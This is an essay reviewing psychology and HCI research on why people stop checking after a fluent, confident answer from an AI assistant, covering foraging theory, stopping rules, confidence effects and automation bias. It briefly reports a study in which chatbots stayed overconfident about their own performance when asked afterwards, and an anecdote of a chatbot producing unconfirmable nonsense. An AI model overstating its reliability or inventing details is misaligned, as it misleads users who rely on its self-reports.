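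Of the 100 players, 96 stayed at ponds longer, on average, than was optimal. Where all ponds held nearly the same number of fish, players stayed 168 seconds on average, while the best policy averaged 100. Where stocks varied widely and travel took 25 seconds, players stayed 207 seconds on average, about three times the optimum of 65. Depending on the environment, they caught fish at 72% to 86% of the best possible rate. Players with the shorter trip left earlier, as the theorem predicts, but individuals differed so much that this could have been chance.

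Players decided when to leave mainly by how long they had waited since the last fish and how long they had waited for that fish. The number of fish caught had no clear effect of its own, even though it was on the screen. In a fifth of moves, players left within four seconds of a catch, often after a long wait. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that players may have been reluctant to "waste" the time they had already invested, a form of the sunk-cost fallacy.

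Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Fishing for the Right Words*, found a similar pattern when people searched in their heads. Sixty German speakers made words from sets of nine letters and could move to a new set after a 25-second delay. If they had left each set after 70% of the time they actually spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster, and 50 of the 60 would have done better. They also responded to something like scent, giving up sooner on sets with rarer letters, which tended to contain fewer words.

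These experiments support the broad idea that people leave when returns fall and when early cues look poor, but they do not suggest that people are naturally quick to quit. Neither does a more recent preliminary experiment with a conversational aid, reported in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026). In that experiment, 44.4% of participants in one group and 38.9% in another stopped within or below the optimal range, so most people in both groups gathered more information than they needed.

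Staying too long at a pond is different from searching too much overall, though. The players were choosing between one pond and the next and could not save time by going home early, whereas someone using an assistant can stop altogether. If people linger in conversations as the players lingered at ponds, they may search a lot but check very little, asking the same assistant several follow-up questions when a leaflet or a pharmacist would tell them more.

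### Relevant text is not the same as truth

In both games, players knew when they had succeeded, because a caught fish moved to a bucket and a valid word brought up the message "Correct!". A person reading about a medicine gets no such signal when they find the right information.

Pirolli and Card defined gain in their tests as the number of relevant documents collected. This works for measuring how well someone searches a library, but it counts a relevant document fully even when the document is wrong. In *Conversations over Clicks* (2025), the first author, who was learning with a chatbot, found that unfamiliar information in a familiar context had a strong scent. One such promising lead turned out to be AI-generated nonsense whose details no outside source could confirm. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates how scent can be strong when the information is worthless.

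A page that repeats what the reader already knows is still evidence for it if the page is independent of the assistant, like the confirming websites in the earlier shop example. But under information-foraging theory, the reader should leave such a page because it adds little new text.

Some software has the same weakness. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) keeps an agent searching based mainly on whether it is still finding new documents. This can prevent pointless repetition, but the controller would count ten new documents as progress even if they all contained the same error.

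One way to repair the theory is to measure gain by how much the user's decisions improve, as in the formula for the value of a check. The theorem's mathematics would still hold, but people can't observe this gain as they read, so they have to go by something else, such as how complete or confident the text seems.

### Predictions that could fail

If researchers infer perceived remaining value from behaviour alone, the theory can explain any result. They can always conclude that people who stopped early thought little was left and that those who went on thought there was more. A fair test needs a separate measure. Researchers could ask people, after they read an answer but before they search, how likely it is that ten minutes of searching would change their minds.

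The foraging account of confidence predicts that when a claim stays the same and only its wording becomes more confident, people will expect less from further search, and those whose expectations fall most will search least. If confident wording shortens searches but leaves expectations unchanged, the account is wrong about why people stop.

The theory also predicts that reducing travel time, by putting an independent source one click away instead of several, should make people visit it more often and leave the assistant's answer sooner. If nothing changes, effort was not what kept them from looking. If users stop early because they can't see the alternatives, a note that two other sources give a different answer should make them search longer.

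An experiment could also test whether people search for new text or for the truth. After reading an assistant's answer, some people could see a page that confirms it independently, and others a page with the same content that is openly copied from the assistant's source. If people forage only for new text, both groups should stop equally soon. If those who see the copy search for longer, they care where a confirmation comes from, which a theory that counts only relevant text can't explain.

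## What rules do people use to decide they know enough?

People can't tell how much another ten minutes of searching would improve a decision, so they need a simpler test for when to stop. Psychologists call this test a stopping rule, whether or not people know they are using it.

### Satisficing and the aspiration level

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the best-known stopping rule in two papers from 1955 and 1956. Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Simon thought people rarely have the time or information for that, so they satisfice, which means they take the first option that meets a standard he called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, can settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without knowing what later buyers would have paid.

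The aspiration level changes with experience. A seller who easily gets good offers raises the asking price, and one who gets none lowers it, so the level tends to move towards what buyers will pay.

In the 1956 paper, Simon imagined an animal that wanders among scattered heaps of food and needs to find only one before it starves, so it can survive without comparing heaps. If one place in 10,000 holds food, each move reveals 1,000 new places, and the animal has 97 moves left, its chance of seeing no food is (1 − 0.0001)^97,000, or about 6 in 100,000.

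Later economists worked out where the aspiration level should be. If an offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and waiting for another one costs c, the seller should accept any offer of at least r, where

(100 − r)/100 × (100 − r)/2 = c

The first factor is the chance that the next offer beats r, and the second is the average amount by which it does. The seller should accept 60 or more if waiting costs 8, but hold out for 80 if it costs 2. People should therefore be choosier when looking again takes little effort, and an assistant makes it very easy to get another answer.

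Unlike a seller, who can see the price of an offer, a reader can see only whether an answer is clear, complete and relevant. People who get used to assistants may come to expect clearer, more complete and more relevant answers without expecting better evidence.

### Five rules for stopping

Satisficing doesn't specify what the standard is. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, describe five candidates, four of them from a 1995 working paper by Nickles, Curley and Benson and one that Browne and colleagues added in 2005. A person shopping for a fridge could use any of them:

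- **Mental list:** the shopper decides beforehand to find out the price, size and running cost, and stops once all three are known.
- **Single criterion:** only one thing matters, such as whether the fridge fits a 60-centimetre gap.
- **Magnitude threshold:** the shopper stops after gathering a set amount of information, such as five reviews, that feels like enough.
- **Difference threshold:** the shopper stops when the latest review adds nothing new.
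- **Representational stability:** the shopper stops when their overall picture of the choice no longer changes.

Representational stability and the difference threshold are easy to confuse. A review might tell a shopper that a fridge has a noisy door without changing their view of which fridge to buy. The shopper could then stop under representational stability, but would read on under the difference threshold because the review gave them new information.

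Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe tested the five rules in 2007 with 115 students, who each did three web searches. They looked for a 32-inch television on Best Buy's website, a job at Amazon, and a map of the Battle of Fallen Timbers, which they then had to draw from memory. Afterwards they explained why and how they had decided to stop. The researchers expected people to use a mental list or a single criterion for the television and the job, because they would know in advance what to look for. For the unfamiliar map, they expected a magnitude threshold or representational stability.

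Gerhart and Windsor repeated the study about ten years later, with a 4K television, the job site Monster.com and a written description of the battlefield instead of a drawing. They had 124 usable sets of answers. Each table cell gives the share of participants in 2007, then in the replication.

| Rule | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | 55%, 54% | 55%, 50% | 12%, 6% |
| Single criterion | 16%, 24% | 12%, 17% | 3%, 6% |
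| Magnitude threshold | 13%, 9% | 7%, 17% | 49%, 57% |
| Representational stability | 9%, 7% | 3%, 6% | 20%, 19% |
| Difference threshold | 0%, 6% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 11% |
| Other | 8%, 0% | 23%, 8% | 10%, 2% |

The main pattern held up well. At least half the participants used a mental list for the television and job tasks, and about half stopped looking at maps when they felt they had enough. Many questions people ask an assistant are probably more like the map task than the television task, because the person doesn't know the subject well enough to make a list. If so, they may stop when they vaguely feel they have enough.

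The changes between the two studies are less certain. Gerhart and Windsor suggest that more people used the difference threshold because websites had come to repeat one another, and that people had become better at shopping for one key feature. But the share of answers the coders couldn't place fell from 13% to 3%, so some of the increases may come from how they sorted the answers. The three coders in the replication agreed only moderately at first. Some significance tests also don't fit the counts. For the job search, Gerhart and Windsor treat 21 uses of a single criterion against 3 of the difference threshold as no reliable difference, though chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction only about once in 7,000 tries.

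Both studies also relied on people's own explanations. Someone who got bored may sincerely report having found everything on the list.

### What moves the stopping point

Experiments that change the search itself avoid this problem. In three experiments published in 2014, Lee, Newell and Vandekerckhove had people make a long series of choices between two options, with clues they could look up before each choice. Without warning, the researchers changed how many clues a person needed to choose well. People generally adjusted how much they searched, though not always by the best amount, and the adjustments differed a great deal between people.

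In the model that best fitted their behaviour, people aim for a certain level of confidence. If their decisions keep leaving them above that level, they start to require less evidence, and if they keep falling short, they require more. By this account, someone left very sure by a run of answers would look for less evidence next time, even if some of those answers were wrong.

A page of search results can also lead people to stop searching. Wu (2014), in *How far will you go?*, distinguishes between giving up on a query, after which the person may try another, and ending the whole task. A good page of results affects the two in opposite ways. Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014), in *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, showed this in a study of 48 university staff, analysing data from 47. The participants believed they were testing a new search engine.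 For their first three queries in each task, they got results the researchers had chosen in advance, whatever they typed. In half of the tasks, the first page held one, three or five relevant results out of ten, always at the top.

| Relevant results on the first page | Left without opening anything | Time spent on the results | Ended the task from that page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 62 seconds | 1% |
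| 3 | 13% | 102 seconds | 10% |
| 5 | 2% | 128 seconds | 28% |

Pages with more relevant results kept people reading for longer and made them more likely to end their search there. This was sensible, because people who had read more relevant results had less left to find. In the other tasks, every first page had four relevant results, but in different positions. When all four came after three irrelevant ones, people left without opening anything 20% of the time, compared with 10% when relevant results came first and were spread down the page. First impressions therefore had some influence even when the amount of useful material was the same.

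Wu and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on it went on to further pages of results less often. On the richest pages, the predicted search time was 102 seconds for someone near the top of the scale and 149 seconds for someone near the bottom. The trait therefore seems to be a poor proxy for a habit of checking.

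People can also overestimate how much they have found. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dostert and Kelly, in which participants stopped when they believed they had most of the relevant information but had found only 51% to 60% of it.

Searches also end because people lose patience. In the thesis *Modelling Search and Stopping in Interactive Information Retrieval*, Maxwell (2019) turned several stopping rules into twelve precise strategies for simulated searchers and compared the simulations with the behaviour of real people in two online studies. Maxwell found that people adapt when they stop, rather than reading a fixed number of results as computer scientists who evaluate search engines commonly assume. No single strategy clearly fitted people best. A simple strategy based on frustration, in which the searcher quits after seeing too much irrelevant material, did well, as did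 strategies that combined frustration with satisfaction at having found enough. The simulations also became more realistic when searchers could glance at a page of results and leave before examining it.

An assistant's answer probably causes little frustration because it contains few obviously irrelevant passages, and it may satisfy readers early because it looks useful from the first line. A reader who then turns to a page of mixed search results will find more irrelevant material, so frustration may end that search sooner than it ends the conversation with the assistant.

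### Felt confidence as a cause of searching

Felt confidence is how sure a person is that their own answer is right, as opposed to the confidence an assistant expresses. People who feel less sure usually look for more information, but they are also more often wrong, so a simple correlation can't show whether feeling unsure or being wrong leads them to search.

In *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) separated confidence from accuracy using a type of visual task in which people briefly see several coloured shapes and judge whether their average colour is closer to red or to blue. The judgment is hard when the average is near the midpoint, or when the average is clearer but the colours are very different from each other. The researchers balanced these two conditions so that people were right about equally often, yet people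 felt less sure when the colours were mixed and were more likely to ask for further information before answering. The result came from only 20 people, but it held in a preregistered replication with 50.

This is the closest laboratory evidence that the feeling of confidence itself controls whether people look for more information. But equal accuracy at first sight doesn't guarantee that a second look is equally useful in both conditions, and people may also respond to any difference in usefulness. The method also doesn't reliably produce a gap in confidence. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, used a similar task but couldn't reproduce the gap, and accuracy differed slightly between the two conditions.

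The 2019 study is still useful because it deducted points for looking again. A right answer earned 5 points, a wrong one lost 5, and a second, easier view of the shapes used up 1. Raising the chance of being right by x gained 10x points on average, so a second look was worthwhile only if it raised that chance by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who was already 95% likely to be right could not gain that much. Using confidence to decide when to look again is a good policy in such a task, as long as the confidence is roughly accurate.

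Desender and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 people. They trained a program to tell high from low confidence, using only trials where the first judgment was correct and nobody could ask for a second look. On the other trials, the program predicted better than chance when people would ask for one. The prediction worked only with activity that followed the first judgment. This fits the idea that people assess an answer after reaching it and then decide whether to continue, though recordings of brain activity alone can't show what caused the choice.

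These experiments provide less evidence about overconfidence. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) notes that overconfidence might reduce search and leave wrong choices in place, but that there is little direct evidence on this. Much of the other evidence is correlational. For example, *Thinking without knowing* (2023) describes a study in which consumers who felt they knew more about buying a home were less likely to use an educational website on the subject, but some of them may really have known enough.

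A recent experiment is closer to the situation of someone who has just read an answer. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) had 86 students diagnose imaginary patients, choosing from four illnesses. One group studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, another could consult the sheet throughout, and a third never saw it. After a first diagnosis, students could ask for more of the patient's symptoms at no charge. Students who had studied the sheet only beforehand asked in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. They were also the most overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 28 percentage points at that stage, compared with 16 for the students with no sheet and 12 for those who kept it.

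These students were no less accurate than anyone else in this part of the study, so the results don't show that a little knowledge made them stop too soon. In an earlier part, where everyone had to see all the symptoms, accuracy hadn't reliably improved as more of them appeared. The students therefore apparently lost little by declining the extra information, although they couldn't have known that. The experiment also changed knowledge and confidence together, so it can't show that confidence alone reduced the requests. Hong and colleagues registered their hypotheses only after collecting the data, and their figures on requests cover 74 of the 86 students.

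A rise in confidence does not always shorten a search. In several experiments in *Confidence and Information Seeking in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Wei (2021) found that people's confidence rose more than the evidence justified at the moment they committed to a choice. This boost faded without a lasting effect on how much information they sought later. Wei also found that people seldom declined to decide, even when doing so would have saved them time. If assistant users behave the same way, an unsure person may be more likely to search a little further than to suspend judgment.

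In all of these experiments, confidence came from the participants' own judgments. The experiments support the claim that feeling sure leads people to search less, but they don't test whether an assistant's confident wording makes people feel surer.

### How an AI answer could satisfy each rule

None of the five stopping rules requires independent evidence, so a complete and well-organised answer could satisfy any of them even if it is wrong. For example, the person with the blood-pressure tablet could read three fluent paragraphs about ibuprofen and decide they know enough without checking another source. This is an inference from the rules' definitions, since the 2007 study and its replication didn't involve AI assistants.

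A **mental list** might consist of whether the combination is safe, how the drugs interact and what symptoms to watch for. The answer has a paragraph on each, so the user can tick off every item after checking only one source. The risk is greater for someone who starts without a list and uses the answer's headings as one. If the answer doesn't mention water tablets, which can make this combination more dangerous for the kidneys, a user who takes them may not realise the list is missing an item.

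A user with a **single criterion** could stop searching at the first sentence, which says that occasional use is usually fine. Whether they stop there depends on how they frame the criterion. The assistant can settle the matter if the criterion is "Is it safe?", but not if it is "Has a pharmacist said that it is safe for me?"

People who use the **magnitude threshold** stop once they have gathered a certain amount of information, and an assistant can produce that amount without any effort from the reader. A user who would once have read three websites before feeling they had enough might now feel that way after one long answer. Someone who counts separate sources instead of words would be harder to satisfy, unless they also count links they haven't opened.

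Under the **difference threshold**, a user stops checking when nothing new turns up. A single answer can't meet this threshold, because the user needs something to compare it with. The user can get a second answer by asking the same assistant a follow-up question, but if the first answer was wrong, the second may repeat the error, as it usually did in Tran's test of a small model. The user would then stop after the second answer without having found the error.

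**Representational stability** also requires more than one look. The first answer gives the user an orderly picture of how the two drugs interact, and the picture stays stable because further replies come from the same assistant and usually fit it. A leaflet might warn against the combination and change that picture, but the user has to open it to find out.

These rules are understandable. On the open web, someone who read until they had enough, or until nothing new appeared, would often have visited several sites by different writers, so they got some independent information even though their rule didn't require it. Now they can follow the same rule inside one conversation with an AI assistant and get almost no independent information.

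An experiment could test this for the mental list, the rule participants reported most often overall in both studies. People would first write down four things they want to know about an unfamiliar medicine. An assistant would then answer either all four or only three, in responses of equal length. Half the responses of each kind would include one wrong answer. The researchers would record which items people looked up elsewhere. If people stop when their list is complete, they should look up the missing item but not the answered ones, even when one of those answers is wrong. If they look up answered items about as often as missing ones, completing the list doesn't make them stop.

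Changing the length while keeping the four items fixed would test the magnitude threshold in the same way. Some participants should get the same text presented as a web article, because people might stop searching just as early after reading a finished page by a human writer. If they do, the effect comes from having a complete answer and not from the assistant.

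## Why can a fluent, confident answer feel sufficient?

A complete answer ends a search only if the reader believes it. The usual explanation of how a confident answer shortens a search therefore has two steps. First, something about the answer, such as its easy prose or sure tone, makes the reader more certain that it is right. Second, this certainty makes further searching seem pointless. The experiments by Desender and colleagues support the second step, but only for people's confidence in their own judgments. Far more research bears on the first step, but much of it concerns typefaces, human advisers or people's own hunches, and not all of it applies to AI assistants.

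### The feeling of rightness

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The ball actually costs 5 cents. The wrong answer is easy to disprove, but it comes to mind so readily that many people never test it.

Psychologists use the feeling of rightness to explain why an answer can seem sufficient. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define it as how right the first solution that comes to mind feels. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) measured it by asking people to give the first answer they thought of to a reasoning problem, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider before answering again. Answers that came faster tended to feel more right, and people spent less time rethinking the answers that felt more right and changed them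 less often. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, found the same pattern with problems about "if–then" statements and probabilities.

The pattern is well supported, but it is a correlation. The researchers recorded how quickly answers came but didn't control it, so an easy problem could explain why an answer came quickly, felt right and needed little rethinking. Rethinking is also different from checking, because a person who thinks again about ibuprofen gains no new evidence.

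A bigger difficulty is that the reader didn't come up with the assistant's answer. Someone who already suspected that ibuprofen was fine may feel that the assistant has confirmed the hunch, and the feeling of rightness could then work much as it does in the laboratory. Someone with no hunch has only the text to go on, so the question is whether text that is easy to read also feels right.

### Does easy reading make people less careful?

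One influential idea about fluency, or ease of reading, is that when a problem is hard to read, people mistake the difficulty of reading it for difficulty in the problem itself, so they think harder. By the same reasoning, an assistant's smooth prose could make a hard question seem easy.

The best-known evidence came from a 2007 study in which Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. Students who saw the problems in a hard-to-read typeface solved an average of 2.45 of the three, compared with 1.90 for those who saw them in normal type.

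*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.43 problems with normal type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The uncertainty range for the effect of hard-to-read type was from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, so any real benefit is probably less than a tenth of the one in the original experiment.

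The original difference came entirely from one problem, about machines making widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students with normal type had solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 with hard-to-read type. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-type group had probably done unusually badly. Defenders of the effect suggested it might appear only in people able enough to benefit from extra thought, but Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students or people who scored well on an intelligence test. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

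Hard-to-read type slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra time reading the words. Such type seems to help memory in some experiments but not in others.

These results remove the main reason for thinking that people would examine an assistant's answers more carefully if the text were harder to read. They don't show whether fluent prose makes a claim more believable, because the experiments changed the typeface of a problem people had to solve. An assistant's fluency lies in the wording and order of an answer people have to accept or doubt.

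### Confident advisers

Tone has a more direct effect on belief than typeface. The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that people who sound surer know more. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the fairly well calibrated one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people also believed that the more confident adviser had been right more often, even when this wasn't so.

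Suppose two advisers make the same predictions, and 70% come true. The first gives every prediction a 70% probability, and the second gives every prediction 95%. They are right equally often, but the first has a better Brier score (0.21 versus 0.27, where lower is better). A client who mistakes confidence for knowledge would hire the second adviser, whose probabilities are less accurate.

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is generally reasonable, because people who know more often do sound surer. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers can see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next.

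The most important limit on this effect is that confidence can reduce credibility once someone finds a mistake. In 2007, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie had people judge witnesses in imaginary court cases. People at first found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. But when they learned of an error, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and the less confident witness could end up more credible.

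The two studies may have found different results because it is easier to spot one confident mistake by a witness than to compare a long list of probabilities with what happened to the stocks. If so, people penalise false confidence when they can see it.

### Do users see the assistant's errors?

Users discover some errors without checking. Someone who is wrongly told that a shop opens on Sunday will go there and find it shut. But someone who takes blood-pressure tablets may take ibuprofen on bad advice and notice nothing, or feel unwell later without connecting it to the answer. People may therefore form their opinion of an assistant mostly from practical questions, where they soon discover mistakes, and then apply it to medical or legal questions, where they rarely find out whether the answer was right.

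Users discover most other errors only by checking, so the number they find depends on how much they check. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and each check exposes 80% of errors. Someone who checks 60 answers at random can expect to find about five errors and has less than a 1% chance of finding none. Someone who checks only 10 has a 43% chance of finding none. People who stop checking because an assistant seems reliable also stop collecting the evidence that could change their minds. In the witness experiments, by contrast, the researchers made sure everyone learned of the error.

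Asking the assistant how well it did may not show how reliable its answer is. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people adjusted their expectations when researchers asked afterwards how they had done, but chatbots did not. Newer chatbots may be better at this. The university still advises users to treat a chatbot's admission of low confidence as a good sign that its answer can't be trusted.

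### Tone, length and detail in AI answers

Two sets of experiments test the first link with text from AI models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people use only a model's explanations to estimate the chance that its answers were right. Each person saw 40 questions.

The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones. They paired a random right answer with a random wrong one and checked how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. People who read ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

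People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% and 55% of these sets right, so anyone who expected a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell the good answers from the bad.

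In a second round, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in stated certainty raised people's estimates for all three models. Longer explanations made people surer without helping them spot errors. People scored 54% with longer explanations and 57% with only an answer and a statement of certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the reader can look somewhere else, and people in these experiments had few good alternatives to the model's answer. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the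 same questions.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI responses separately. They had 304 Americans judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a 100-point slider, read an AI response to each, and set the slider again. Low-detail responses gave one fact and one citation, while high-detail responses gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Low-confidence responses used hedges, high-confidence responses used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses used neither. The table converts their results on whether participants changed sides into odds.

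| Feature of the response | Compared with | Odds of changing sides | Extra movement towards the AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| High detail | Low detail | 2.4 times as high | 3.7 points |
| Medium confidence | Low confidence | 2.1 times as high | 5.8 points |
| High confidence | Low confidence | No reliable difference | 3.4 points |

Detail and confidence did not reliably strengthen or weaken each other's effects. The 3.7-point figure for detail deserves some caution because the paper prints the same average movement for both levels of detail, which looks like a misprint. The table also doesn't prove that emphatic language is less persuasive than a neutral tone, because the researchers compared each only with hedged language.

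The result for medium confidence matters most in practice. The researchers noticed that the model hedged only when asked, so its default was the neutral, medium-confidence tone. An assistant can therefore be persuasive without saying "undoubtedly". The difference in persuasion was larger between hedged and plain statements than between plain and emphatic ones, and people whose initial beliefs were weak changed their views the most. Many people who ask an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine probably start with weak beliefs.

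None of this movement shows overreliance. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its responses. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position more often after a hedged response (about 23% of cases) than after a neutral or emphatic one (about 18%). When the hedged response is right, moving away from it leads towards underreliance.

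### Confidence that readers supply themselves

People may think an AI system is confident before it has expressed any confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched another "participant" or a "robot" decide which of two grainy images contained faint stripes, then rated how confident it had seemed from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices the same way, with matching speed and accuracy. On average, people rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the human's at 46.

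The gap was 57 to 48 when the only difference was the label "computer algorithm". It shrank to 63 to 59 when the task was to pick the more populous of two countries, and disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

Beliefs about ability explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, people first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but people still rated the first as more confident (59 versus 55). So besides inferring knowledge from confidence, which is called the confidence heuristic, people also infer confidence from presumed knowledge. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that the two inferences could reinforce each other.

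People also took faster choices as a sign of confidence, more so for the robot than for the human. An assistant's speed can depend on its software and on how busy the servers are, so a quick reply doesn't necessarily indicate confidence.

In another experiment, when an adviser disagreed with people, their odds of changing their choice were about four times as high if the adviser was an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers didn't ask participants in this experiment how confident the advisers seemed, so the result doesn't show that perceived confidence caused the difference.

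All of these experiments used simple choices between options rather than written answers. The researchers planned them between December 2022 and September 2024, and people have had much more experience with AI since then. The gap also narrowed as people watched the robot make more choices, though it didn't disappear. The experiments are good evidence that the label alone can change how sure a system seems, but weaker evidence about how people read a chatbot's prose today.

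### Believing an answer and leaving it unchecked

The evidence that tone and detail affect belief is fairly strong, but these studies did not measure whether people stopped looking for independent evidence.

| Research | What people did | Did it measure outside checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rightness | Reconsidered their own answers | No |
| Price and Stone | Judged advisers | No |
| Tenney and colleagues | Judged witnesses | No |
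| Steyvers and colleagues | Estimated whether answers were right, and answered some questions | No, and the short-answer groups had instructions not to look anything up |
| Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues | Rated their beliefs before and after a response | No, and everyone had instructions not to use outside sources |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Rated a system's confidence, or took its advice | No |

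A ban on looking things up is sensible in a study of belief, since a participant who found the answer elsewhere would no longer be judging the text. But with such a ban, even a large change in belief can't show that people checked less.

The size of the change in belief also doesn't show whether people will stop checking. In the earlier shop example, looking at the website is worthwhile until the chance that the answer is right passes 93.75%. A tone that adds 5 points would justify stopping for a reader who goes from 90% to 95%, but it would make no difference to a reader who goes from 70% to 75% and should still check, or to one who was already at 96%. For the drug interaction that someone would give up ten hours to avoid, the same kind of check stays worthwhile until about 99.8%. People don't calculate such thresholds, but if they stop once they feel sure enough, an average change in belief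 doesn't show how many of them reached that point.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured reliance by how closely people's written responses resembled the AI's advice. People who relied on the AI more were afterwards more confident in both it and themselves. Those who chose to take the advice wrote more detailed responses but failed to check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information. However, participants chose whether to use the AI, and people who dislike checking may be more likely to ask for advice. Participants also rated their confidence after the task, so relying on the AI may have made them confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

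## What did automation research find about people who stop monitoring?

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators have measured checking directly. In some experiments, they recorded every reading a person opened before accepting a machine's advice. This research began long before chatbots, as aircraft and power plants became largely automated, leaving people to watch for faults.

In this research, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and automation bias means using the system's advice in place of one's own search for information. Either can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it, such as a driver not noticing a road closure that the satnav didn't show. Either can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows wrong advice, such as a driver turning down a farm track while following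 the satnav.

### Missing what the machine misses

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work at a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

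When monitoring was their only task, people were very good at noticing the automation's failures, no matter how reliable it was. So they were able to monitor it, but neglected it when they also had other work to do.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges and points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

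| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused errors that people rarely made without it, but it improved their overall scores. If every event mattered equally and people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. If the errors it caused were more serious than the others, such as ones that crashed the plane, it would stop being useful at a lower failure rate.

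Only one person followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. On average, participants underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently rely on a machine they consider fallible. Those who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this is only a correlation.

### Opening the evidence and missing it

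When an operator misses a malfunction, researchers can't tell from the miss alone whether the operator checked for it. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey addressed this problem in an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of them each participant opened before accepting it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without having verified it properly.

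Manzey and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own that complicated this picture. In the first, 56 engineering students looked after the air supply of a simulated space capsule, 42 of them with a diagnostic aid. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. The students had passed a test on the procedures, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to check the aid's diagnoses because the aid wasn't perfect.

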